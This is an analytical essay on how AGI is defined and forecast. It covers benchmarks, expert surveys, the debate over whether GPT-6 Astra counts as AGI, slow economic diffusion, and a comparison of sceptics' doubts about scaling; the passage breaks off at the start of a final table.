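OpenAI's charter defines AGI by its effects, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Narayanan and Kapoor agree that such systems would matter enormously, but point out that nobody can test in a laboratory whether a system meets this definition. Whether an AI outperforms a medical researcher depends partly on whether society lets it run experiments on patients, however capable it is. People could confirm that a system met the definition only after it had spread through the economy. The charter also doesn't say how to count work. If AI outperformed people at every desk job but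 no manual job, its status as AGI could depend on whether one counted workers, hours or wages.

Other researchers care about a system's inner workings, such as whether it understands causes or makes plans as people do. They can't observe these directly, so they test behaviour instead, and developers keep building systems that pass the tests without those inner workings.

Definitions based on tests are the easiest to apply. Metaculus, a forecasting website, needs criteria that someone can check. One of its questions is when a single system will pass a conversation test, solve puzzles about ambiguous pronouns, do well in a school mathematics exam and learn the video game Montezuma's Revenge. The criteria for a harder question include a two-hour conversation with judges trying to expose the machine, and a robot that can assemble a model car. Metaculus's question list for July 2026 showed forecasts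 of August 2028 for the easier set of criteria and October 2032 for the harder one.

Dan Hendrycks and colleagues made a more systematic attempt in *A Definition of AGI* (2025). They define AGI as an AI with the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They use a psychological theory based on human test results to divide cognition into ten areas, including knowledge, mathematics, working memory, vision and speed, and give each 10% of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but both models got zero for storing long-term memories.

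The total depends heavily on the choice to weight the ten areas equally. A system that was perfect in nine areas but couldn't store memories would score 90%, even though it would forget each day's work overnight. If memory storage carried half the weight and the other nine areas split the rest equally, that system would score 50% and GPT-5 would score 32%.

Narayanan and Kapoor object that test-based definitions encourage developers to beat the tests without making systems useful. That is a real danger, but Hendrycks's approach gives separate scores instead of a single pass mark, so people who disagree about how to weight them can still agree about what a model cannot do.

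### The effect on forecasts

A survey of AI researchers shows how much a question's wording can affect the answers. In late 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 people who had recently published in leading AI venues. They asked one group when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and another when machines would be able to do this for every occupation. They told both groups to consider what would be feasible, not what employers would adopt.

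Each person gave three dates, each paired with a probability. The team fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The average curve reached a 50% probability in 2047 for all tasks and in 2116 for all occupations.

This gap of 69 years is hard to justify, because occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap but suggested several possible causes. The people asked about occupations had first considered particular ones, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have made the difficulties more vivid. They may also have thought more about physical work or, despite the instructions, about adoption. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

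Answers also changed with the format of the question, even when the definition stayed the same. When asked for the year in which machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task, people gave answers averaging 17 years away, but their answers implied 34 years when they were asked for the probability by certain fixed years.

Sarma and colleagues attribute the later date for occupations partly to economic deployment, but the survey question explicitly excluded adoption. Their conclusion that definitions explain only some of the disagreement about AGI is better supported. People with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data still reach very different forecasts.

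The next round of the survey, from December 2024, produced earlier dates but a similar gap. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives the dates as 2042 for tasks and 2098 for occupations. Only about 10% of those invited replied, and the survey probably under-represents researchers at the leading companies, who publish less than they used to.

Neither round of the survey is a reliable guide to when AGI will arrive. In 2023 respondents expected it to take about 27 years before AI could solve a famous open problem in mathematics, but OpenAI announced a solution to one within three years. When asked which occupations machines would take over last, they most often named jobs in computing and mathematics, which AI companies are now automating quickly. The survey is still good evidence that a forecast for "AGI" means little without the exact question.

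### Whether AGI has already arrived

In February 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in *Nature* that AI already had human-level intelligence. Their article, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, judges machines by the standard people apply to each other. They don't require a machine to speak every language or master every science, because no person does. They also don't require it to be free of errors, work as a human mind does or surpass the best experts. They considered the breadth and depth of what language models could already do enough to count as human-level intelligence.

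A month later, the best model scored under 1% on ARC-AGI-3. Chen and his colleagues could accept that result without changing their minds, since a person can be generally intelligent and bad at video games. François Chollet, who defines intelligence by how efficiently a system learns new skills, would see it as evidence that the model lacked something essential.

The launch of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September made the dispute more public. At the launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people might eventually date the creation of AGI to around then, and perhaps to Astra itself (Live Science, *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*). Three days later, Nvidia's Jensen Huang declared that AGI had arrived (Diario TI, *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada*). Brockman shared Huang's post and wrote that the AGI era was beginning "whether you view it as this model,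 the last one, or the next one" (Business Today, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). AGI is not much of a threshold if people can date its arrival to any of three models.

Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called the model impressive and felt vindicated by its use of symbols, but did not accept that its success on ARC-AGI-3 proved it was AGI. He later complained that Huang had offered neither evidence nor a definition. Marcus's own definition was a list of ten achievements that he and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, drew up for a bet about what AI would be able to do by the end of 2027. The list includes writing Pulitzer-worthy books and making Nobel-worthy discoveries. Marcus estimated that Astra could do one or two of the ten, but hardly any human could do many more.

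| Standard for AGI | Does Astra meet it? |
| --- | --- |
| Broad competence comparable to a person's, with errors allowed (Chen and colleagues) | Yes, as earlier models already did |
| Outperforming people at most economically valuable work (OpenAI's charter) | Unknown |
| Acquiring any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person (ARC Prize) | Not shown; ARC Prize does not treat Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 as proof of AGI |
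| Ten demanding achievements (Marcus and Brundage) | One or two, according to Marcus |

Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes that OpenAI did not formally claim in its launch materials that Astra was AGI. The results OpenAI published don't settle whether Astra meets the definition of AGI in the company's charter. Astra scored 72.6% on a test of operating a computer, 59.3% on realistic office tasks and 41.4% on automating workflows with several steps. These scores cannot show whether Astra outperforms people unless people take the same tests. GDPval, a test based on professional work in 44 occupations, comes closer to the charter's definition. OpenAI created GDPval but reported no result for Astra, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026).

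Researchers were also divided that autumn. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes a poll of 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews in early October. The poll defined AGI as a system that could do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its training. About 22% said AGI already existed, 24% expected it within two years, and 19% expected it in three to five. The sample is too small to draw strong conclusions about researchers in general. But the respondents disagreed about whether AGI exists even though they had read the same definition, so a shared definition is not enough to settle the question.

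Some of the disagreement over Astra is factual. Marcus predicted that it would have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks, and users can test that prediction without first deciding what AGI means.

### Generality without a line to cross

Even a perfect definition of AGI might draw an arbitrary line across a gradual change. In their book *AI Snake Oil* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor describe a ladder of generality, on which each step reduces the effort of getting a computer to do a new task. Early machines could do only the job their builders had wired them for. With programmable computers, people could write new software instead of building new hardware. Machine learning replaced some of that programming with examples, and pretrained models reduced the number of examples needed. With language models that follow instructions, people can often just describe the task they want done.

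In Narayanan and Kapoor's view, language models are unusually general, but so was the programmable computer in its day. They think that an unknown number of steps remain before AI can do any economically valuable job as well as any person, and that researchers have been bad at predicting how far each step would take them and what the next would be.

A scale of AGI levels can still include useful thresholds. In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind rate systems separately for performance and breadth. A "competent" AGI would match at least the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, while an "expert" one would match the top tenth. With several thresholds instead of one, researchers can say that a system has progressed without saying that AGI has arrived.

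Smooth progress can also have an abrupt effect. In the model of AI research by Cunningham and colleagues, gradual gains can push progress past a threshold where its acceleration becomes self-sustaining. Such a threshold would matter a great deal, though it might not match anyone's definition of AGI.

Some critics also reject the ladder because they think intelligence comes in different kinds. In *Debates on the nature of artificial general intelligence* (2024), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell writes that AI researchers often treat intelligence as a capacity to achieve goals, and think a machine could have any amount of it. Many biologists and psychologists who study animals and children instead see a collection of general and specialised abilities that suit a creature's body and way of life. If this second view is right, a system might exceed people in some abilities and lack others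 indefinitely, and adding up its abilities would not show whether it had reached the human level.

Yann LeCun argues that people are not general either. In December 2025 he illustrated this by treating the optic nerve as a million fibres, each of which is either on or off. There are then 2^1,000,000 possible images. A visual task with a yes-or-no answer assigns one of the two answers to every image, so the number of possible tasks is

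2^(2^1,000,000)

LeCun estimated that the connections in a brain could store about 3.2 × 10¹⁵ bits, which allows at most 2^(3.2 × 10¹⁵) different brains. Even if each one did a different task, together they could do only a tiny fraction of all possible tasks. He thinks people see their own intelligence as general because they cannot imagine the tasks they are unable to do.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. This seems right, because almost all of the tasks in LeCun's calculation are random lists of answers that nobody would want a machine to produce. LeCun's argument refutes the idea that people can learn everything, but most definitions of AGI refer only to the work that people do.

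LeCun, Judah Goldfeder and others proposed a replacement for AGI in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026). They would aim for systems that can learn to outperform people at any important task, including tasks people can't do, and would judge those systems by how quickly they adapt. They expect specialised systems to do better than one system built to be good at everything. But someone still has to decide which tasks are important, and a system that could quickly learn any of them would be general in the ordinary sense.

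### One factor behind many scores

Benchmark results offer some evidence against the view that abilities are separate. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, even in different subjects. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), Greg Burnham of Epoch AI examined this with principal component analysis. The method finds the weighted combination of scores that accounts for the largest share of the differences between models, then a second combination that accounts for the largest share of what remains.

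A simple case shows how such a factor arises. If every pair among k benchmarks has the same positive correlation r, the first component accounts for a share of the variation equal to

(1 + (k − 1)r) / k

A single number would account for only 10% of the variation in models' scores if ten benchmarks were unrelated, but 73% if every pair had a correlation of 0.7.

Burnham's first and dominant component looked like overall capability. The second, smaller one reflected which kinds of task a model was good at. He jokingly called it "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models, which were strong at acting as agents but weaker at vision and mathematics, scored highest on it.

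Burnham saw two possible explanations for the result. Skills may generalise, so that a model trained to program also gets better at law, or developers may work on every benchmark at once, so that newer models are better at everything for separate reasons. A common factor in benchmark scores could then reflect a model's release date, just as children's shoe sizes correlate with their reading ability because both increase with age. To tell the explanations apart, researchers could train otherwise identical models on one skill and check whether unrelated skills improved too.

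In 2024, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac found a similar common factor across 591 models and 12 tests. They were reluctant to call it general intelligence and suggested it might be general achievement, since the models could have learned the tested knowledge in training. Their distinction is a version of Chollet's between intelligence and skill.

A common factor also can't reveal a weakness that every model shares. If all models score zero on a test, their scores don't vary, so the test contributes nothing to the analysis. For example, GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for storing long-term memories, so comparing them would not show that this ability was missing. The factor supports comparing language models on a single scale, as the Epoch Capabilities Index does, but it is much weaker evidence that the top of the scale is human-level intelligence.

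### AGI as a research goal

Researchers could have reasons not to aim for AGI, whether or not it is a coherent idea. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* that the goal makes several existing problems in the field worse.

Their most important argument is that definitions of AGI contain choices about values but look purely technical. OpenAI's charter measures success by economically valuable work, which leaves out much that people value but nobody pays for. A more extreme example is OpenAI's reported agreement with Microsoft, under which OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues doubt that such a target would lead engineers to the most beneficial products.

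The definition had legal consequences because Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended on whether AGI had arrived. According to the newsletter essay *Why there is no AGI*, the companies replaced this clause in April 2026 with a fixed date in 2032. If so, two companies with strong reasons to define AGI precisely decided that a fixed date was more useful than a definition.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also describe "generality debt", by analogy with the debt that programmers create when they postpone necessary work. A developer who promises a system for every purpose can put off deciding who will use it, for what and how well it must perform. The system's safety is then hard to test, because engineers normally test a product under its expected conditions of use. The word "general" makes these decisions easier to postpone because it can mean many different things, such as handling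 many tasks, many kinds of data or situations absent from training.

They also worry that incentives and luck can determine which goals researchers pursue. For decades, most of the field neglected neural networks for reasons that turned out to be wrong. They fear that concentrating on AGI could repeat the mistake. They are even wary of ARC-AGI, which Chollet designed partly to encourage new ideas, because publicity has turned it into another contest for the top score.

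They recommend that researchers pursue many specific goals, divide computing resources more evenly among those goals, and let more disciplines and affected communities help choose them.

One reply is that a vague goal can still guide good research. The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave AI its name, aimed to make machines simulate every feature of intelligence. Nobody could have said exactly what would count as success, yet the field that grew out of it produced a great deal. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues partly agree. They say that disagreement over ideas such as privacy and fairness can be healthy, and that they can't rule out a version of the AGI goal that avoids their objections. They still prefer to drop the goal because they think the hype around the term would distort even a careful definition.

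The history of AI raises a harder objection for those who would replace AGI with many specific goals. General methods have often done better at a task than methods designed for it, as Sutton argued in *The Bitter Lesson*. A single language model can now translate, program and answer medical questions, tasks for which researchers once built separate systems. If that pattern continues, dividing resources among many specific goals could slow progress towards each of them. But specific goals have also led to great successes. Although DeepMind set out to build general intelligence, its best-known contribution to science is AlphaFold, a specialised system that predicts the shapes of proteins.

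This argument has little bearing on forecasts. AGI could arrive even if it is a bad goal, especially since the companies with the most compute are pursuing it.

### Slow diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor's doubt about impact would remain even if everyone agreed that a system was AGI. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI with electricity and the internet. After someone invents a better model, companies still have to build useful products, and people and organisations have to change how they work, which usually takes much longer. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their buildings and production around them, about forty years after the first power stations. Growth in the Industrial Revolution averaged less than 3% a year and was remarkable because it continued for decades.

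They therefore think a company's declaration of AGI would have no immediate practical consequences. They contrast AGI with the first atomic bomb, whose builders could see at once that it worked and whose use soon changed world politics. They also don't expect AGI to give one country a lasting lead, because knowledge of how to build models spreads quickly. In their view, the country that uses AI most effectively will gain more than the one that invents the best model.

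Suppose AI could do, at no cost, the tasks that take up 60% of an economy's working time, while the other 40% still needed people. If workers moved to the remaining tasks, output could rise to at most 1/0.4, or 2.5 times its original level. That would add about 3% a year to growth if spread over thirty years, or about 20% a year if spread over five. The AI is equally capable in both cases, so whether it causes a shock or a long boom depends on how fast people adopt it. The work that still needs people also limits the total gain, which is why Narayanan and Kapoor expect the slowest sectors to hold back growth.

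People who expect a rapid transformation answer that AGI, unlike electricity, could help with its own adoption, because a system that could do most mental work could also design products, reorganise firms and train staff. Narayanan and Kapoor are very sceptical that AI agents will simply replace employees, because each use needs careful testing and many delays come from laws and institutions. Their argument is strongest for medicine or construction, where mistakes are dangerous and regulators must approve changes, and weaker for work that is already digital.

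AI companies are the clearest example of fast adoption. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) gathers public evidence that they have nearly finished handing over the execution of research work to AI. By November 2026, Claude was writing more than 90% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase. OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for each day of human labour, up from 3.1 in August. Agent workdays measure how much the company uses AI rather than how much it gains, but this large change in working practices still took months rather than decades.

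*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) lists reasons to expect AI research to be automated before other work. The research is mostly digital and has many clear measures of success, and AI companies understand their own processes and have a strong competitive motive to automate them. Other industries may not follow as quickly, since a hospital, for example, has few of these advantages.

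Many experts seem to expect larger effects than Narayanan and Kapoor do if AI improves fast enough. *Expert survey sees higher GDP growth, job losses from AI* (Chivers, 2026) describes a survey of economists, technology workers and professional forecasters. In the fastest scenarios for 2030, American growth could reach levels not seen since the Second World War, while a smaller share of people would be in the labour force.

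*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compares American adults with staff at Anthropic, where the research took place, to find out whether people disagree about AI's economic effects because they expect different abilities or because they expect abilities to have different effects. Over half of the staff thought that by 2030 AI could do at least 80% of their current work, while only 5% of American workers thought so about their own jobs. But in both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and this link was about equally strong. The groups therefore seem to differ more about what AI will be able to do than about how that would affect jobs.

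These are opinions, and the similarity between the groups doesn't show that either is right about unemployment. The same survey also offers some support for slow diffusion. On tasks that suit AI, 59% of Anthropic staff said that AI cut the time needed to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of American adults who use AI at work. Staff may have better models and more suitable jobs, but access to AI clearly doesn't bring everyone the same gains.

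Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to change the world. A model may be able to plan a chemical experiment, but people decide whether to give it a laboratory and a budget. Narayanan and Kapoor expect businesses to avoid deploying AI without adequate oversight, because failures are expensive. OpenAI abandoned the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, which fits this expectation, but one company's decision is limited evidence that competitors will show the same restraint.

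They concede that if AI could improve itself without limit, its impact might include sudden jumps, even if most industries adopted it slowly, and they want early-warning systems for this. But they point out that definitions of AGI don't capture self-improvement. A system might speed up AI research enormously while being unable to do most jobs, or do most jobs without being able to improve itself.

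## Which doubts can be held together

Two doubts are logically independent if a person can consistently hold either one without the other. An imaginary case is enough to show this, because the case only has to be possible.

### Four cases

Suppose that loss keeps falling along Hoffmann's curve until it is almost at the floor, and the resulting model writes better than anyone about every subject in its training text, but it needs thousands of examples to learn a procedure invented last week, while a human trainee needs three. The power law has held, but the model fails any definition of AGI that requires learning new work as people do.

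Ilya Sutskever's view is close to this. In his November 2025 interview with Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he said that more pretraining makes a model better at everything, more or less uniformly, but that present methods "will go some distance and then peter out" because models generalise far worse than people. He compared them to a student who becomes an excellent competitive programmer by practising for 10,000 hours, and said that a student who does very well after 100 hours will probably have the better career.

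The opposite is also possible. Suppose that pretraining loss stops following the power law in 2029 and barely falls again, but a small team finds a method that learns as efficiently as people do and reaches AGI on existing chips. People who doubted the law would have been right about it, but wrong if they had concluded that AGI was far away. Sutskever pointed out that AlexNet, the 2012 network that began the present boom, needed only two graphics chips, and that no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64. Patel replied that the transformer won people over only after researchers had tested it with more and more compute, and Sutskever agreed. He expects a system that learns like a person in 5 to 20 years.

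A person who doubts pretraining may therefore still want a lot of compute. In July 2026 Sutskever's company gained access to Nvidia's newest computing platform, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026). Exame's *Nvidia investe na startup mais secreta da IA* (2026) reports that this should multiply the company's training capacity by ten, and that Sutskever said he had research worth scaling. The company had shown no product and given no public demonstration in two years, so outsiders can't judge whether he is right.

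In a third case, everything scales but AGI is not a real threshold. Suppose AI can do 30% of all paid work in 2027 and five percentage points more each year. It can do more than half in 2032 and all of it in 2041. Either could reasonably define AGI, but the dates are nine years apart, and nothing unusual happens in either year. Sutskever gives a different reason to doubt the threshold. He says a human being is not an AGI, because people lack most knowledge and rely on learning as they go. He imagines a superintelligence as a brilliant 15-year-old who can learn any job but has not yet learned one. On its first day, it would count as AGI if the definition required the ability to learn most jobs, but not if it required already being able to do them.

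AGI could arrive without quickly changing the economy. A system might pass every laboratory test in 2030, while hospitals, courts and builders take another fifteen years to reorganise around it. Sarma and colleagues note that a computer scientist who forecasts AGI by 2030 and an economist who forecasts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

### Who holds which doubts

Sarma and colleagues sort experts into scaling maximalists, advocates of a paradigm shift, and economic sceptics, and divide the second group into a nearer and a more sceptical end. They call these ideal types and say that real people often hold mixed views. Eight doubts that a person can either hold or reject give 256 combinations, so four types leave out many of them. For example, Sarma and colleagues assign the most sceptical type a date of 2050 or later, but Sutskever, who also thinks present methods are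 insufficient, expects a human-like learner much sooner.

The table below shows whether and when eleven people affirmed or denied each doubt. Narayanan and Kapoor share a row because they write together. A dash means the person takes no clear position in the works listed after the table. Sara Hooker's position on the law comes from *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* (Dubach, 2026), which discusses her paper and gives as a main point that scaling laws reliably predict only pretraining loss.

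| Person | Law | Supply | Returns | Pretraining | Abilities | Sufficiency | AGI concept | Impact |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amodei | Denies, 2024 | Denies, 2023 | – | – | Denies, 2026 | Denies, 2026 | Partly affirms, 2024 | Denies, 2024 |
| Sutskever | – | Affirms, 2025 | – | Affirms, 2024 | Denies, 2025 | Affirms, 2025 | Affirms, 2025 | Denies, 2025 |
| LeCun | – | – | – | – | – | Affirms, 2026 | Affirms, 2025 | – |
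| Chollet | – | – | – | – | Denies, 2019 | Affirms, 2019 | Denies, 2024 | – |
| Marcus | Affirms, 2022 | – | Affirms, 2025 | Affirms, 2025 | Affirms, 2022 | Affirms, 2025 | Denies, 2026 | – |
| Ord | – | – | Affirms, 2025 | – | – | – | – | – |
| Hooker | Denies, 2025 | – | Affirms, 2025 | – | Affirms, 2025 | – | – | – |
| Naam | – | – | Affirms, 2026 | – | – | – | – | – |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | – | Affirms, 2024 | Affirms, 2024 | Undecided, 2024 | Affirms, 2024 | Affirms, 2024 | Affirms, 2025 | Affirms, 2025 |
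| Mitchell | – | – | – | – | – | – | Affirms, 2024 | – |

| Person | Sources of the marks |
| --- | --- |
| Amodei | Supply: his 2023 estimate about data, quoted by Villalobos and colleagues. Law: remarks of November 2024. AGI concept and impact: *Machines of Loving Grace*, 2024. Abilities and sufficiency: *The Adolescence of Technology*, 2026 |
| Sutskever | Pretraining: his NeurIPS talk, December 2024. The rest: his interview with Patel, November 2025 |
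| LeCun | AGI concept: his calculation about possible visual tasks, December 2025. Sufficiency: his interview with Alliancy, September 2026 |
| Chollet | Abilities and sufficiency: *On the Measure of Intelligence*, 2019. AGI concept: his criterion for the arrival of AGI, 2024 |
| Marcus | Law and abilities: an article of March 2022, which he quotes in 2025. Returns, pretraining and sufficiency: Marcus, February 2025. AGI concept: the ten achievements he applied to Astra, 2026 |
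| Ord | *The Scaling Paradox*, published by Forethought, 2025 |
| Hooker | *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, 2025, with the law as in Dubach |
| Naam | Naam, September 2026, on returns to AI research |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Supply, returns, abilities and sufficiency: their 2024 essay on scaling. Pretraining: *Is AI progress slowing down?*, with Ströbl, 2024. AGI concept: *AGI is not a milestone*, 2025. Impact: *AI as Normal Technology*, 2025 |
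| Mitchell | *Debates on the nature of artificial general intelligence*, 2024 |

More than half of the cells are blank, and some marks apply to only part of what their column covers. For example, Amodei and Sutskever were both talking about the supply of data, not chips. Ord uses the power law in his calculation but doesn't defend it as a forecast, so his cell for the law is blank.

Four of the nine rows of sceptics have no mark for sufficiency, because Ord, Hooker, Naam and Mitchell don't claim in these works that present methods will fail to reach AGI. A journalist who cites them as experts who think scaling won't reach AGI goes beyond what they wrote. Amodei and Sutskever disagree about whether present methods are enough, but both expect a large economic effect if AGI arrives. Amodei also shares some of the sceptics' dislike of the term AGI.

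People who share a doubt can still disagree about the prospects of deep learning. In March 2022 Marcus wrote that deep learning was "hitting a wall". Marcus recalls that Yann LeCun publicly mocked him, answering that AI was not hitting a wall and neither were cars with AI-powered driving assistance. LeCun published his own case for a different kind of AI the same year. His positions were consistent because he expected deep learning to keep improving and thought that developers should use it to predict the world rather than text.

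### One essay, several doubts

Narayanan and Kapoor's 2024 essay on scaling combines more doubts than almost any other short piece. It concludes there is "virtually no chance" that scaling alone will lead to AGI. The table lists its main claims in order.

| Claim | Doubt it supports | Role in the conclusion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bigger models have been more capable so far | None | A concession |
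| Scaling laws measure word prediction, which users don't care about | Abilities | Removes an argument for scaling |
| No known regularity guarantees further new abilities | Abilities | Supports uncertainty, not failure |
| Models may learn only the kinds of task in their training data | Abilities and sufficiency | The main premise |
| Developers already use the easily available data, and more will cost more | Supply and returns | Not needed |
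| Trends can stop suddenly, as those in processor and aircraft speeds did | Returns | Not needed |
| Synthetic text fills gaps but won't replace human text | Supply | Not needed |
| Customers want cheaper models, so bigger ones make little business sense | Returns | Not needed |
| Training compute will probably keep growing for now | None | Weakens the case that scaling will stop |
| Company leaders have watered down the meaning of AGI | AGI concept | Not needed |
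| An unknown number of steps remain on the ladder of generality | AGI concept | Weakens any confident forecast |

The shortest argument for the conclusion uses only the fourth claim. If models can't go beyond the kinds of task in their data, and AGI must be able to do any valuable job, including new ones, then more scaling won't produce AGI, whether or not data is scarce or large models are profitable. But Narayanan and Kapoor call the evidence for the fourth claim incomplete and say only that they lean towards it, which is too weak to support "virtually no chance". They cited models' poor results on tests of learning unfamiliar tasks, but Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 have since weakened that evidence.

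A second argument is that scaling will stop before it reaches AGI. The essay's claims about data and business belong here. For example, Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that transcribing all of YouTube would yield far less text than Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens. YouTube had 150 billion minutes of video, which would yield about 30 trillion tokens at 150 spoken words a minute, but most of it has little or no usable speech. But to show that scaling will stop too early, they would need to know how much scaling AGI requires, and they say nobody knows.

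The commercial argument is also narrower than it seems, because it concerns the size of models, and a developer can stop making models bigger while still increasing training compute. Its proponents inferred that GPT-4o was smaller than GPT-4 because it cost a quarter as much and was at least as good. But they also point out that small models need more training to reach the same performance. Llama 3's 8-billion-parameter version used about 20 times as much training compute as the first Llama model of similar size.

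Combining the doubts could justify more confidence that scaling will fail than any one of them does alone. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 60% chance that models can't go beyond their training tasks, a 60% chance that data runs out too early and a 60% chance that companies stop paying too early. If the three are independent, the chance that none of them happens is 0.4³, or 6.4%. But Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that developers can always get more data at a higher price, which makes the last two largely the same obstacle. Counting them as one raises the chance to 16%.

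The word "alone" may explain their confidence better. If reasoning, tools and new training methods all count as additions to scaling, the conclusion is very likely true, because developers have added all of them since 2024. Sutskever said in 2025 that companies were using more compute for reinforcement learning than for pretraining, but his source was Twitter posts, which *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) calls vague and sketchy. On this reading, the conclusion has little bearing on whether the companies will reach AGI.

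### Doubts that conflict

Two of the eight doubts contradict each other by definition. Someone who doubts the returns assumes that the power law holds and objects to the price, while someone who doubts the law denies that it will hold. A person can consistently say that one or the other will stop progress, or that scaling will be a bad investment either way. Marcus argues that it will be a bad investment. He expected many AI companies never to earn back their investments because their products were unreliable and they were competing on price, and this argument doesn't depend on the shape of the loss curve.

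Other conflicts depend on how strongly someone states a doubt. If benchmark scores have nothing to do with ability, flat scores can't show that ability has stopped growing. But a milder critic might say only that leaked answers and special preparation push scores up every year. In that case, a score that stays flat despite this help is good evidence of a plateau, while a rising score is weak evidence of progress. Marcus argued in 2022 that the tests did not capture comprehension. In 2025 he relied less on scores than on particular mistakes, such as an earthquake in Montana that Grok 3 made up. That avoids the contradiction, but a list of mistakes can't show whether mistakes are becoming rarer.

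Another consistent approach is to replace the benchmark with a better measure, as Naam did with OpenAI's records of real research tasks. Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that METR's time horizon doubles with every five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Naam used this to estimate that GPT-5.6 Sol should manage coding tasks about 16 times as long as the research tasks that OpenAI's models completed equally reliably. His argument for a plateau depends on the flat trend in the research tasks rather than on this gap, because both lengths could be growing equally fast with a constant 16-fold gap between them.

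Doubt about the AGI concept conflicts with the unqualified claim that scaling won't reach AGI, because whether that claim is true depends on how AGI is defined. Scaled-up language models had already reached AGI by the standard of Chen and colleagues in *Nature*. Narayanan and Kapoor avoid the conflict in their essay by defining AGI as the ability to do any economically valuable job as well as any person. LeCun avoids it by talking about human-level intelligence instead of general intelligence. Someone who thinks that no definition is good enough can still doubt that scaling will produce a system able to run a hospital ward, but should state that doubt without using the term AGI.

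### Doubts linked by evidence

Logically independent doubts can still become more or less likely together. Sutskever and Chollet think that models learn inefficiently, and they treat this as a doubt about sufficiency. An inefficient learner also uses up data faster. If demand for text grows 2.4-fold a year, a method that needed a tenth of the data would postpone the shortage by 2.6 years, and one that needed 1/100,000, roughly the ratio of a 13-year-old's data to Llama 3's, would postpone it by 13 years. One discovery about learning could therefore answer both doubts. They are still logically independent, since a program that learns Go by playing against itself can be very inefficient and never run out of games.

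Doubt about returns can also create a shortage of compute. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that investors unsure of the returns will pay for a moderate increase, then wait to see how the products sell before deciding on the next. Larger projects also take longer to build. At fivefold growth a year, a tenfold increase in compute takes about 1.4 years. If investors waited one more year before each tenfold step, growth would fall to about 2.6-fold a year, even if chips and electricity were available.

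Some investors are already acting on such doubts. In early 2026, Dubach reported that hedge funds' bets against AI-linked electricity companies were near a five-year high.

Returns depend less on whether present methods are enough than many sceptics assume, so people who share doubts about the methods can make different financial forecasts. Marcus expected unreliable models to lead to a market correction. Sutskever also thinks that present methods won't be enough, but he told Patel that companies could earn "stupendous revenue" even if their technology stalled. He thought they might not make much profit, because their products would be so alike.

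### The same mistake among believers in scaling

Believers in scaling also use evidence for one step to defend another. Sarma and colleagues summarise the argument that present methods will reach AGI. The scaling laws have held for a long time, and there is no principled reason for them to fail at a particular scale. Models also have a wide range of abilities, which suggests that they are learning something general about intelligence. Only the second point, which is based on what models can do, supports the claim that present methods are sufficient for AGI. Without it, the loss curve is as consistent with the first imaginary case, a perfect predictor that can't learn a new job, as it is with AGI.

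People often skip the steps between a model's inputs and the outcome they predict. In May 2022 Nando de Freitas, then at DeepMind, wrote that "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!", in a post that Marcus quotes. When Sam Altman posted that there was no wall, he answered those who thought progress was stopping, but not those who thought it was heading towards the wrong thing. Laws that regulate models above a certain amount of training compute involve a similar jump, from inputs directly to danger. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) asks whether any level of compute marks a change in a model's risks.

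A model can improve at every task its training covers and still be slow to learn one that its training left out. Sutskever has a plausible explanation for why this is so easy to overlook. The term AGI became popular as a reaction to narrow systems, such as chess programs that could do nothing else. Pretraining then improved models at nearly everything at once, so it looked like the way to make general AI.

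## Observations that would tell the doubts apart

An observation tells two doubts apart only if someone who holds one should expect it and someone who holds the other should not. A disappointing new model tells very few doubts apart, because it could result from a break in the power law, a shortage of chips or a mistake in training. The table gives a more specific observation for each doubt.

| Doubt about | Observation that would support it | Why a rival doubt would not lead anyone to expect it | Who could check |
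| --- | --- | --- | --- |
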